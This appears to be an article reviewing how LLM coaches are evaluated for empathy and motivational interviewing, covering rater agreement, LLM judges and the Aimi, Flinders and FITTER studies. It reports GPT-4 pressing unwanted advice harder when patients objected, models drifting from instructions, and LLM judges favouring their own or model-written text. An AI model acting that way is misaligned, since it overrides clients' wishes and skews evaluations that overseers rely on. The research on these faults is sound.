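*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three communication experts, a larger group of paid online raters and three LLMs scored 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions. The online raters gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called it dismissive, while one online rater thought it validated the other person's emotions.

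For six of the questions, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. Their ratings agreed more with the online raters' (median weighted kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Weighted kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, with partial credit for near misses. Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated both sets of lay ratings and made them look alike. Even so, an expert's score is weak evidence of whether a particular client felt understood.

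The client is the best judge of perceived empathy, and a trained coder is the best judge of how well a response fits the coaching method. Much of the evidence for parity, including the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, comes from raters who were neither clients nor trained coders.

### What the empathy scores measure

Most of those 15 studies used a single question, which is quick and can be good enough to compare averages, but each rater decides what the question means. One may give higher scores for warm phrases, and another for a practical answer that takes the problem seriously.

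A validated instrument has several questions, and its developers have checked that the answers are consistent with one another, that scores are reasonably stable and that they relate to other measures as expected. Maida and colleagues used one such questionnaire, the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, in their multiple sclerosis study. It was designed for patients who have just seen a doctor, and they rate, for example, how well the doctor let them tell their story, so it loses some of its validity when strangers use it to rate one email.

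Other instruments score the text or the practitioner's skill. Kumar and colleagues used EPITOME, which covers three signs of empathy in a written reply, and Lend an Ear, a newer set of questions that also covers bad habits such as unsolicited advice. For MI, coders often use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) manual.

| Measure | What it was designed to capture | Usual rater |
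|---|---|---|
| Single question | A general impression of one reply | Any reader |
| CARE | A patient's experience of a consultation | The patient |
| Perceived Empathy questions | How understood, accepted and cared for a reply would make someone feel | A reader or the recipient |
| EPITOME | Warmth, understanding and exploration in a written reply | A coder |
| Lend an Ear | Good and bad listening habits in a conversation | A coder |
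| MITI 4.2 | How skilfully a practitioner uses MI in a session | A trained coder |

Under the MITI thresholds given in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), good practice means at least two reflections per question, with at least half of the reflections complex, and fair practice means one reflection per question, with 40% complex. Coders also give overall scores from 1 to 5 for technique and for the relationship with the client. Users rated GPTCoach highly for empathy, but it made so few reflections that it would fall far short of even fair practice. This comparison is approximate because the GPTCoach coders' labels don't correspond exactly to MITI's.

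The coders in the study by Jha and colleagues did not know who had written the therapist's lines, and this blinding probably worked. Two psychiatrists who tried to tell an addiction psychiatrist's lines from those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 identified the LLM's lines with only 56% accuracy. Their sensitivity (d′) was at most 0.25, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. At a d′ of 0.25, a rater who mistook half of the human transcripts for an LLM's would correctly identify only 60% of the LLM transcripts.

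Adding questions to a scale does not guarantee that it measures empathy, because readers often form one general impression and repeat it in every answer. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, even experts answered eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions so similarly that the questions were largely redundant. A high empathy score may therefore partly mean that the reader liked the reply.

### Two studies that disagree about education

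Lay raters also differ among themselves. In *DiaGuide-LLM*, Skjervold, Sævig and colleagues (2025) collected 113 questions about diabetes, along with health professionals' answers, from public websites, mostly Norwegian and Danish. GPT-4o answered the same questions, with instructions to be compassionate and concise. Its replies averaged 122 words, compared with 115 for the professionals. In Norway, 273 people, most of them with diabetes, gave 1,810 evaluations. They saw only one of the two replies to each question and scored it from 1 to 5 on knowledge, helpfulness and empathy, with a single item for each.

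GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the professionals on empathy, knowledge and helpfulness. Participants in the lowest education group (primary and lower secondary) rated it higher for empathy (3.91 against 3.55), knowledge (4.07 against 3.77) and helpfulness (4.00 against 3.73). Participants with four or more years of higher education rated it higher for empathy and helpfulness. Among those with one to three years, no difference was significant.

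The abstract also reports that raters preferred GPT-4o in 46.7% of evaluations and the professionals in 23.3%. These can't be percentages of 1,810 individual choices, because no rater compared two replies. The percentages and their very wide confidence intervals match 14 and 7 out of 30, so they probably come from about 30 comparisons of grouped scores. The averages are better evidence than these percentages.

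In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite pattern in Germany. They showed 224 people one question from a health forum, then a physiotherapist's reply, then one from ChatGPT running on GPT-4. On five empathy questions that the team wrote, 85.7% of participants favoured ChatGPT overall. Each step up in education multiplied the odds of favouring it by 1.86 (95% interval 1.28 to 2.70). For example, if 80% of people at one education level favoured ChatGPT, about 88% would favour it at the next.

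The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only 13 of the 224 German participants had at most a lower or intermediate school certificate, so the study provides almost no evidence about people with little schooling. Its trend comes mainly from differences between people with a university entrance qualification, vocational training or a degree. In Norway, GPT-4o's lead was also clearer among people with four or more years of higher education than among those with one to three. Both results therefore fit a lead that is large among the least educated, smaller in the middle and larger again at the top.

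The replies may also have appealed to different readers. In the German study, ChatGPT's reply had about 290 words, with numbered sections and detailed exercises, while the physiotherapist's had about 55. Graduates may be more likely to see a long, structured answer as a sign of care. In the Norwegian study, where the replies were similar in length, plain wording may have mattered more, and Skjervold and colleagues suggest that it helped readers with less education. Neither team tested these explanations.

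Chance is at least as plausible an explanation for the differences by education. Skjervold and colleagues report GPT-4o's lead in empathy as Cliff's delta, the probability that a random GPT-4o score beats a random human score minus the probability of the reverse. The delta was 0.18 in the lowest education group and 0.12 in the highest, and the intervals overlap so much that the two groups may not differ. In the German study, only 32 people did not favour ChatGPT on empathy, and the team used them to estimate the effects of five characteristics at once. The physiotherapist's reply also always came first. Two such studies can't establish how education affects ratings. That would take a trial that gives the same varied set of replies to people of all education levels.

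### How raters can disagree and still find the same gap

Raters can agree that LLM coaches write more empathic replies on average while disagreeing about almost every reply. In this invented example, Anna and Ben each score eight replies for empathy on a scale of 1 to 5. Human coaches wrote four of the replies, and an LLM coach wrote the other four.

| Reply | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2 | 4 |
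| Human 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Human 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Human 4 | 4 | 2 |
| LLM 1 | 3 | 5 |
| LLM 2 | 5 | 5 |
| LLM 3 | 3 | 3 |
| LLM 4 | 5 | 3 |

Anna and Ben both give the humans an average of 3 and the LLM an average of 4, so they agree on the gap of one point, which is about one standard deviation. But they differ by two points on half of the replies. Within the four human replies, and within the LLM's four, Anna's score doesn't help predict Ben's.

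The intraclass correlation calculation starts with the eight replies' average scores, which are 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 5, 3 and 4. Their variance is 6/7, which is multiplied by 2, the number of raters, to give 1.71. The corresponding figure for the raters' disagreement is 1.14. With two raters, the correlation is the difference between these figures divided by their sum: (1.71 − 1.14) / (1.71 + 1.14) = 0.2. That is poor agreement, and all of it comes from the gap between the LLM and the humans.

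Even when raters disagree, a study with many replies can reliably estimate the average gap between language models and human coaches, because random disagreements cancel out. The score of a single reply remains unreliable until more people have rated it. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.2, averaging ten raters gives a reliability of 0.71. A developer who wants to find the worst replies before clients see them therefore needs far more ratings per reply than a researcher who only wants to know whether the models or the human coaches did better on average.

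Published reliability figures can be hard to compare because some describe one rater and others an average. Schulz and colleagues had three physiotherapists judge the clinical quality of the two replies, and report a reliability of 0.826 for the average of all three, which works out to about 0.61 for a single rater. Chi and colleagues report single-rater values for their lay readers of 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsement. Even the average of ten such readers would have a reliability of only about 0.47 on endorsement.

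Adding raters helps only if their disagreement is random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same calibrated rubric to score 360 mental health replies by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Inter-rater reliability was only 0.09 to 0.30, and it was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. Some of the psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave most weight to cultural context.

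Averaging such scores can make human coaches and the LLM look equal even when no rater scored them equally. If a safety-minded expert rates human coaches one point higher, and an expert who values engagement rates the LLM one point higher, the average gap is zero. Adding a second safety-minded expert would change the result. Experts may agree more about coaching because it is usually less dangerous than a mental health crisis, but a motivational interviewing trainer and a personal trainer could easily disagree in the same way about a reply that offers a plan. Studies should report each expert's gap as well as the average.

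### Scoring by similarity to a human therapist

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers use software to score responses. Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, took 154 counselling sessions from public websites and YouTube, including demonstrations and role-plays as well as real counselling. For each of the therapists' 3,706 turns, they gave GPT-4o mini the preceding conversation, asked it to write the next reply, and compared that reply with the therapist's in two ways.

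The first measure was cosine similarity. A small language model converts each reply into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Identical replies score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.29. The second measure used DeepEval, a framework in which a language model follows a scoring prompt, to rate how well the reply fitted the context from 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.72.

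A reply with low similarity to the therapist's isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a client says he knows he should walk more but is exhausted after work. The therapist might ask what time of day he has the most energy, while the model reflects that he wants to be active but work leaves him exhausted. Both replies are sound motivational interviewing, but they would not score as very similar. Replies with opposite meanings can also score as similar, because "keep up the evening walks" and "give up the evening walks" share most of their words and their topic. Cosine similarity measures how closely the model's reply matches what one therapist said at one moment, and that therapist may not have chosen the best reply.

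A score for contextual fit allows for different wording, but it depends on another language model's judgement, and Teferra and colleagues call it a black box. GPT-4o mini's replies were much longer than the therapists', which may have raised its scores. A score of 0.72 also has no clear meaning without a comparison. The team did not score a second therapist's reply to the same client or a reply from an unrelated session, either of which would help show whether 0.72 is a good score.

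The correlation between the two measures was −0.01, so replies that more closely resembled the therapist's did not tend to score higher on DeepEval's measure of fit to the context. The measures may capture different qualities, or at least one may be mostly noise, and the correlation can't show which. Neither measure shows clinical quality, because no clinician rated GPT-4o mini's replies and no client received them. The study also can't show that GPT-4o mini matches therapists, because it used the therapists' replies as the standard and did not score them separately.

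Both scores also fell by an average of 0.0005 as a session went on. If this is the change per turn, the total drop over an average 24-turn session is about 0.01, which is too small to matter.

### When LLM judges are reliable

An LLM judge can also score replies on the same questions that human experts use. Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The median weighted kappa was 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.58 among the experts. It was only 0.33 between online raters and the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the conversations much as Gemini did.

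LLM judges did best on questions where experts agreed with one another, which were mainly about something visible in the text. The experts' kappa was 0.76 for whether a reply explores the other person's experience, and Gemini matched it. The experts' median kappa was only 0.29 for whether a reply conveys understanding. For whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, the experts' kappa with one another was 0.49, but Gemini's kappa with the experts was only 0.17. A developer relying on Gemini as a judge could therefore miss replies that dismiss a client's feelings.

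LLM judges have also done fairly well at rating motivational interviewing. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) scored replies to sustain talk from 0 to 3 on goal persistence (whether the reply keeps the change in view) and relational attunement (whether it respects the client's position). Two LLM judges often disagreed about goal persistence at first (kappa 0.33), but agreement rose to 0.60 once they had to quote the words that kept the change in view. Human raters might benefit from the same rule.

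After this change, kappa between the two model judges was 0.73 for the full goal persistence scale and 0.74 for attunement. Three people with two years of counselling training reached only 0.13 and 0.42 among themselves, and one of them had counted pushing the client as persistence. The models' high agreement doesn't prove they were right, because they could share a mistake. The judge gave therapists much higher attunement scores in sessions that experts rated good than in poor ones (1.56 against 0.49), which is a better sign of accuracy. Goal persistence scores were slightly higher in the poor sessions, where therapists tended to push.

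LLM judges are better at ranking models than at giving them absolute scores. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four judges and found that they ranked models consistently on guidance and informativeness but used the rating scale differently. Their rankings were less certain for emotional qualities, and less reliable still for safety and relevance. An LLM judge is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a coach than for checking whether one meets a fixed threshold.

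### Whether LLM judges favour text like their own

These checks don't compare human replies with LLM replies, which is the comparison that matters most here. People wrote the supportive replies that Kumar and colleagues used, and GPT-5.6 wrote all those in the study by Chi and colleagues. A judge could rank replies accurately within each group, yet score every LLM reply half a point too high. It would agree well with experts in both studies but find a lead for the LLM where none existed.

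There are good reasons to suspect that LLM judges favour text written by LLMs. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) in which five LLMs chose between human-written and LLM-written descriptions of products, papers and films. For products, the five LLMs chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The LLMs showed no clear extra preference for their own text (1.9 percentage points, interval −0.8 to 4.6). The size of the bias may differ for coaching messages, but using a judge LLM from another company would not necessarily remove it.

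Newer models seem to favour their own answers over those of other models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked the same answers, a comparison that avoids mistaking a good answer for favouritism. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 positions. Showing the names reduced the preference slightly, so the models were probably responding to style or content rather than to the author's identity. Answers twice as long also ranked about 1.3 positions higher.

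The LLM judges studied by Ansari and colleagues assessed only answers by LLMs, while those reanalysed by Żatuchin were older models that always had a human text as the alternative. In a comparison of human and LLM coaches, a bias toward the judge's own output and a bias toward model-written text could both favour the LLM. In the sleep study by Ong and colleagues, GPT-4 rated replies by Llama 2 rather than its own, but it may still have been biased toward model-written text.

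LLM judges can favor their own answers even when the scoring criteria are strict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it was their own. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and an all-LLM panel could still share a preference for model-written text.

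Researchers can test whether an LLM judge favors LLM replies by having the judge and trained coders score the same sample of human and LLM replies, matched for length. If the judge scores both kinds of reply half a point higher than the coders do, its comparison is still fair. If it scores only the LLM replies half a point higher, researchers can subtract that half point from the LLM's lead.

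## What happens over a whole coaching conversation

Most of the raters in these comparisons, human or machine, scored one reply at a time. In a session, the quality of a reply also depends on what came before it. One reflection can show a client that the coach has understood her, but five in a row may leave her wondering whether the coach has anything to add. Advice to walk at lunchtime may be welcome after she has explained why she wants to be fitter and when she is free, but before that the coach is guessing. The coach also has to help her move from talking to some kind of plan, and raters can't judge whether that has happened from a single reply.

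An early GPT-4 counsellor did well on single replies but less well over whole sessions. In *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling*, Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a summary of motivational interviewing (MI) and the role of Dr. Anderson, an animated alcohol counsellor. They picked 12 moments from recorded counselling sessions and had GPT-4 write an alternative to the counsellor's next line. Forty members of the public rated both lines from 1 to 7 without knowing which was GPT-4's. GPT-4 averaged 5.60 for empathy and 5.98 for appropriateness, compared with 3.85 and 3.93 for the counsellors.

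Readers rated the counsellors' lines just below the midpoint of the scale for appropriateness, even though the lines came from sessions labelled as high quality. One reason may be that the lines were transcribed speech, with fillers such as "you know" that sound natural in conversation but clumsy in writing. Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* that GPT-4's heavy use of complex reflections came across as redundant over whole sessions. A reader who sees only one of those reflections can't notice this.

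### How coders score a session

To measure MI fidelity, a coder divides a transcript into utterances and gives each one a code from a manual. One such manual, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), covers the client's words as well as the coach's. Its second version has 15 main categories for the coach, with separate codes for advice given with and without permission. The coder calculates ratios and percentages from the code counts. The coder also rates the whole session from 1 to 7 on qualities such as empathy, starting at 4 and moving up or down.

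Suppose a client called Marco has agreed to talk about exercise. The coach asks what he would like to change, and Marco says he wants to play football with his son without stopping for breath. "You'd like to keep up with him," the coach replies. Marco says work takes up every weekday. The coach answers that these years with his son won't come again. Marco agrees, because the boy is nine and will soon stop asking him to play. The coach asks whether he gets a lunch break. Marco says he does, and that he could walk then on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The coach asks what might stop him, and Marco admits he would stay at his desk if it rained.

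| Code | What earned it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | What he would like to change; what might stop him | 2 |
| Closed question | Whether he gets a lunch break | 1 |
| Simple reflection | He would like to keep up with his son | 1 |
| Complex reflection | These years won't come again | 1 |
| Change talk | Wants to play; his son will soon stop asking; could walk twice a week | 3 |
| Sustain talk | Work takes up every weekday; would stay in if it rained | 2 |

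The coach made two reflections and asked three questions, a reflection-to-question ratio of 0.67. One of the reflections was complex, and two of the questions were open. Three of Marco's five coded statements, or 60%, were change talk.

In such a short exchange, one decision by the coder can change the result a lot. If another coder thought "You'd like to keep up with him" added something to what Marco had said, the share of complex reflections would rise from 50% to 100%. Each decision affects the share less in a longer session, but coders still have to distinguish simple reflections from complex ones.

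These scores can also improve while the coaching gets worse. If the coach had replaced the question about lunch with another complex reflection, the ratio would have risen to 1.5 and the share of complex reflections to 67%, but Marco might have left without a plan. The counts would be the same if the coach had asked about lunch breaks first and Marco's son last. The usual thresholds set only a minimum, so there is no penalty for too many reflections.

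Few teams have coded whole sessions in this way. Karve et al. (2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that deliver MI and found that most systems were at an early stage and few had been rigorously tested. Smoking was the most common subject, according to FAU's *Chatbots the New ‘Doc?’*, a summary from the reviewers' university. All 15 studies in the review reported that the systems were feasible and acceptable to users, but only six checked fidelity to MI, as Jha and colleagues point out. Most of this literature therefore cannot show that the systems practised MI.

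### The Aimi study

Shenoi and colleagues did code whole sessions, and compared an LLM coach with a human and a rule-based coach. Their LLM coach, Aimi, runs on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Like GPTCoach, it calls the model several times for each reply. One call checks whether the client has met the goals of the current MI stage and, if so, moves the session on from engaging to focusing, evoking or planning. Other calls check whether the client has gone off topic or, during planning, now wants a different goal. If the client wants a new goal, the session returns to evoking. The model then plans its reply using techniques that suit the stage, and a final call turns the plan into a message.

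The team tested Aimi in Singapore in February and March 2025. Eighteen adults aged 21 to 40, recruited through the research centre's own channels, each had three text sessions of about 20 minutes. In one they talked to Aimi, and in another to a member of the research group who had taken a ten-hour online course in MI and a two-day refresher. In the third they talked to the rule-based coach, which followed a script from earlier studies, and answered by clicking on set replies. All 18 played a physically inactive person, although 12 already met exercise guidelines. An MI expert coded every transcript.

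The table shows the median scores and the p-value for the difference between Aimi and the novice.

| Measure | Aimi | Novice human | Rule-based coach | p, Aimi and novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Complex reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Open questions | 90% | 61% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Client change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% | 0.001 |
| Empathy, rated by the expert (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.99 |
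| Overall rating of the coach (1 to 7) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.75 |

Aimi asked a significantly larger share of open questions than the novice and drew out significantly more change talk. It also scored higher on reflections per question and complex reflections, but those differences were not significant, and a study of 18 people is too small to show whether they are real.

The result for change talk is the most interesting, because change talk is central to MI. But the clients were actors, and most already exercised, which made it easy for them to give good reasons for exercising. Change talk from someone who has avoided exercise for ten years would mean more. The 67% for the rule-based coach is even harder to interpret, because its clients could only choose among answers that the designers had written. The figure therefore partly measures how many of those answers favoured change.

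The human benchmark was also low. The novice had about as much training as a keen volunteer might get, and both coaches received a median overall rating of 4, the score the coder starts from. Shenoi and colleagues describe this as average competence. In three quarters of its sessions, Aimi made 0.92 or fewer reflections per question, below the one per question that the MITI manual treats as fair practice. This comparison is approximate because the two manuals count slightly differently. The study supports the claim that Aimi coached about as well as a beginner, but it doesn't show how Aimi compares with experienced coaches.

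### What the participants thought of the three coaches

After each session, participants rated their coach on seven qualities, including empathy, engagement and working alliance. The three coaches did not differ significantly on any of them in the overall tests. The median empathy rating was 4 out of 5 for both Aimi and the novice, and 3.25 for the rule-based coach. In a direct comparison, the novice scored higher than the rule-based coach on alliance (p = 0.04), but the overall test for alliance was not significant (p = 0.11).

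These ratings can't establish that Aimi matched the novice. Participants clicked through a fixed script with one coach and had a conversation with the other two, but their ratings of the three didn't clearly differ. The lack of a clear difference between Aimi and the novice therefore means little. With 18 people, a paired comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. Five of the seven overall p-values are also 0.99, which is hard to believe given medians such as 3.88, 3.50 and 3.00 for motivation. The team may have adjusted the p-values for the number of tests, which would make real differences even harder to detect.

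The written comments did differ between the coaches. Participants found Aimi fluent and attentive to what they had said, but their most frequent complaint was that it kept paraphrasing them. One said it repeated his sentences and "it got kind of annoying after a while". Others said it asked questions when they wanted suggestions. The novice seemed warmer and more personal, but took a median of 38 seconds to reply, compared with about 5 seconds for Aimi, and one participant lost interest while waiting. A novice on the telephone would not have had this delay. The difference in speed also made it easy to guess which coach was human, so the blinding probably failed.

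The complaint about paraphrasing is surprising, because Aimi made fewer reflections than MI trainers recommend. Part of the problem was length, which participants mentioned, but the medium may also have mattered. A spoken reflection shows that the coach heard the client, but in a chat the client's own sentence is still on the screen just above the reflection, so a reflection that adds nothing looks like padding. If so, LLM coaches that work by text should reflect less often than the manuals recommend, or make sure that each reflection adds something.

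Participants who wanted direct advice were partly disagreeing with MI. One objected to being asked how walking would help his health, and thought the coach should tell him. He was playing a part, so he had to invent an answer that a real client might have had. Another participant's complaint was more justified. She asked Aimi for a suggestion and got one phrased as a question. MI allows a coach to give advice with permission, and a client who asks for advice has given that permission, so Aimi was stricter than MI requires.

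The novice and the rule-based coach received similar complaints. One participant called the novice's answers "merely words of encouragement", and another said the rule-based coach never gave him a plan. All three coaches were supposed to reach the planning stage within about 20 minutes. A longer session might have prevented some of these complaints, but Shenoi and colleagues did not test one.

### GPT-4 as an impatient coach

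Researchers at Flinders University in Australia found nearly the opposite fault in 2025. They had GPT-4 conduct MI with simulated patients and analysed the conversations with a standard tool for assessing MI skills. According to the university's *Can AI coach us to a healthier future?*, GPT-4 started fairly well. It made complex reflections, affirmed the patients' strengths, sought their collaboration and avoided confrontation. Later it told them what to do at length, with bulleted lists of suggested actions, and tried to end the conversation. When patients reacted badly to the advice, it pushed the advice harder.

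A test of single replies can't reveal the last of these faults, because it appears only when a client objects and the model has to respond. In MI, an objection is a sign that the coach has moved too fast, and the coach usually responds by going back to listening. The university's account gives no scores, so it is unclear how large the problem is or how GPT-4's advice compared with a human coach's.

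Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the two Huang teams in earlier sections, compared GPT-4 with human therapists in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*. They trained a classifier on 133 public demonstrations of MI, labelled as high or low quality, to predict the label from the therapist's language. On 632 items, the therapists' responses were rated high quality 52.7% of the time and GPT-4's 38.5%. A revised prompt raised GPT-4 to 46.8%, still significantly below the therapists (p = 0.026), so the paper's title is more favourable to GPT-4 than its results are.

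These percentages could be too high or too low. The scores are the classifier's predictions, and no users rated GPT-4's replies, although the paper calls its outcome "user-perceived quality". High-quality sessions far outnumbered low-quality ones in the original set, so the team had GPT-4 write extra dialogues until they had 598. GPT-4 must have written more than three quarters of the 598. If most of the extra dialogues showed poor counselling, as balancing the set would require, the classifier could have learned to treat GPT-4's style as a sign of low quality. Two of its four strongest predictors of low quality were apostrophes and articles such as "the", and GPT-4 used more of both than the therapists did. The 632 items also far outnumber the original sessions, so unless they are parts of sessions, GPT-4 must have written many of the supposedly human ones.

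The comparison between the two prompts is more useful, because GPT-4 wrote both sets of replies. The share of high-quality items rose from 38.5% to 46.8%, a gain of 53 items out of 632. The paper's test statistic doesn't match its p-value, but a gain this large would be significant at the 5% level however much the two sets of high-quality items overlapped.

The revised prompt told GPT-4 to ask permission before advising, avoid words like "need" and "must", dwell less on health risks and combine simple reflections with complex ones. GPT-4 then gave advice without permission less often (d = −0.26) and used slightly more simple reflections (d = 0.09). But it also used more words about health (d = 0.22) and more words in the "need" category (d = 0.26). The count includes "need" in both "what do you need?" and "you need to walk more", so some of the increase in that category may be harmless.

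### Whether the faults come from the prompt or the model

GPT-4 gave too much advice in the Flinders study but reflected too much as Dr. Anderson. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. For Dr. Anderson, Steenstra and colleagues gave GPT-4 a summary of MI principles and told it to keep each reply under 150 characters, which is too short for a bulleted list.

Language models seem to give too much advice by default because of their training. Huang and colleagues suggest that raters reward answers that seem immediately useful. GPTCoach's chain of prompts removed most of the advice that GPT-4 gave without permission, without retraining the model.

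Language models seem to make too many reflections because of their instructions. Jha and colleagues refined a detailed prompt to raise adherence to motivational interviewing, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 and Grok 3 write alternatives to a psychiatrist's lines in 34 real sessions with people who used alcohol, tobacco or other drugs. All three models made more than 2.8 reflections per question, compared with the psychiatrist's 1.2. About 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. The prompt is a more likely cause than the training, because all three models shared the prompt but two different companies had trained them.

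This was excellent work by the manual's standards. Gemini ranked first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7, even though the ranking penalised long replies. The models' median replies ranged from 27 to 46 words, while the psychiatrist's was 7 words. Some participants found Aimi repetitive even though it gave fewer than one reflection per question. Clients who got nearly three, in replies several times as long as a human coach's, could well have found the coaching unbearable. A developer who tunes a prompt to raise fidelity scores may therefore make the coach more tiresome, because the manual doesn't lower any score for too many reflections.

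Both faults involve timing, and existing workflows check only part of it. Aimi used calls to the model to check the stage, the subject and the client's goal, but not whether the client had just asked for advice or was tired of hearing her own words repeated. A developer could add a call for each. When a client asks for ideas, the system could offer a few and ask what she thinks of them. That would be consistent with MI and might have satisfied the participant whose request was answered with a question.

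To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model, researchers would need to test each of several prompts on several models. The *You tell me* (2024) dataset varies the prompt but not the model. It contains 12-turn conversations between users and two GPT-4 agents, only one of which was instructed to follow MI. Repeating this with other models would show whether the same instructions produce the same fault in them too.

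The clients in such a test should also be harder to please than the volunteers who talked to Aimi. For *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, two researchers played clients who each had specific reasons for their behaviour. Their motivation would rise only if the model addressed those reasons, so it couldn't succeed just by being agreeable. Real clients are better still, and some teams have recruited them. Mahmood (2025) tested an MI chatbot with 106 smokers. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), a paper on the same system, used MISC to code the chatbot's turns and the smokers' change talk, and the CARE questionnaire to measure perceived empathy.

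### Drift in long conversations

Drift is a gradual departure from instructions as a conversation gets longer. The Flinders conversations fit this, since GPT-4 began with reflections and ended with lists. GPTCoach also strayed from its session structure when it relied on a prompt alone. Shenoi and colleagues cite Laban and colleagues (2025) for the general finding that LLMs perform worse as a conversation goes on, and they designed Aimi's workflow partly to prevent this. The idea is that a model follows a short instruction about the current stage more reliably than a long prompt from many turns earlier.

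The idea is plausible, but the Aimi study doesn't test it. The team had no single-prompt version of Aimi for comparison, so they couldn't show that the workflow made the difference. They also scored each session as a whole, which would hide a decline towards the end. Jörke and colleagues did compare a chain of prompts with a plain model, but only on single replies.

Other studies use long transcripts but can't detect drift. Jha and colleagues used real sessions with a median of about 64 therapist turns, but before each turn the model saw only what the client and the psychiatrist had actually said, never its own earlier replies. The team did this to keep the conversation coherent, but it also meant that a model's mistakes couldn't affect later turns. If the model lectured the client at turn 20, at turn 21 it continued from the psychiatrist's better reply and the client's response to that.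 Teferra and colleagues found a very small decline over a session, but this is weak evidence against drift because GPT-4o mini was also continuing a therapist's conversation each time.

A proper test would have the model continue from its own earlier replies and would score each part of the session separately. Suppose one coach gives no unpermitted advice in its first 20 turns, then gives it in half of the last ten. A second coach gives it in every sixth turn throughout. Both have given unpermitted advice in 5 of 30 turns, or 17%, but only the first got worse as the session went on. A test of only the first ten turns would miss this. Some increase in advice towards the end is appropriate because planning comes last, so researchers would have to compare each part with the same stage of a human coach's session and separate the advice clients asked for from the advice they didn't.

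Such a test would also need to cover more than one session. Aimi's sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and Steenstra and colleagues told GPT-4 to finish within 15. A programme like Active Choices runs for months. By the end, an LLM coach would be working from a long history of its own messages, and it could copy any habit in them, such as opening every reply with a paraphrase. Current models may be less prone to this than GPT-4 or Llama 3.3, but a developer can't tell that from their scores on single replies.

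## Whether the advice fits the person and is safe

An LLM coach can practise motivational interviewing well throughout a session and still recommend a plan that the client shouldn't follow. Suppose a client who takes insulin tells his coach that he wants to start running before breakfast. A reply that praises his determination and sets out a sensible beginner's programme would probably earn high marks for empathy. But running can lower blood sugar, and the programme could be dangerous for him if he doesn't know how to manage that before he sets off.

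Advice can also fail because the client can't afford it, has a disability that rules it out, or never chose the goal behind it. A woman who wants more energy to play with her children may get a weight-loss plan, because many people who ask about exercise want to lose weight.

Clinicians found several mismatches of this kind in exercise plans by FITTER, an experimental system that runs on Alibaba's small open model Qwen3.5-9B. In *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had FITTER write plans for 400 people who had had cancer or a stroke, using their medical records and activity data. One plan called for a recumbent cycle that the patient didn't have. Another began too gently for someone who was already fairly active. One reviewer worried that a patient's fentanyl, a strong opioid, could cause a fall during exercise.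 In 19 of the 55 reviews with written comments, clinicians said the plan made too little use of the patient's equipment or goal.

FITTER had a list of each patient's equipment, so a developer could add a step that checks the plan against that list. But in 13 reviews the clinicians wanted to know more about what the patient could physically do, and checking a finished plan can't supply that missing information. A coach can ask the client for it, whereas FITTER worked from records alone. Li and colleagues had to invent the patients' goals and equipment because the records didn't include them.

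### Ten questions from a weight-loss service

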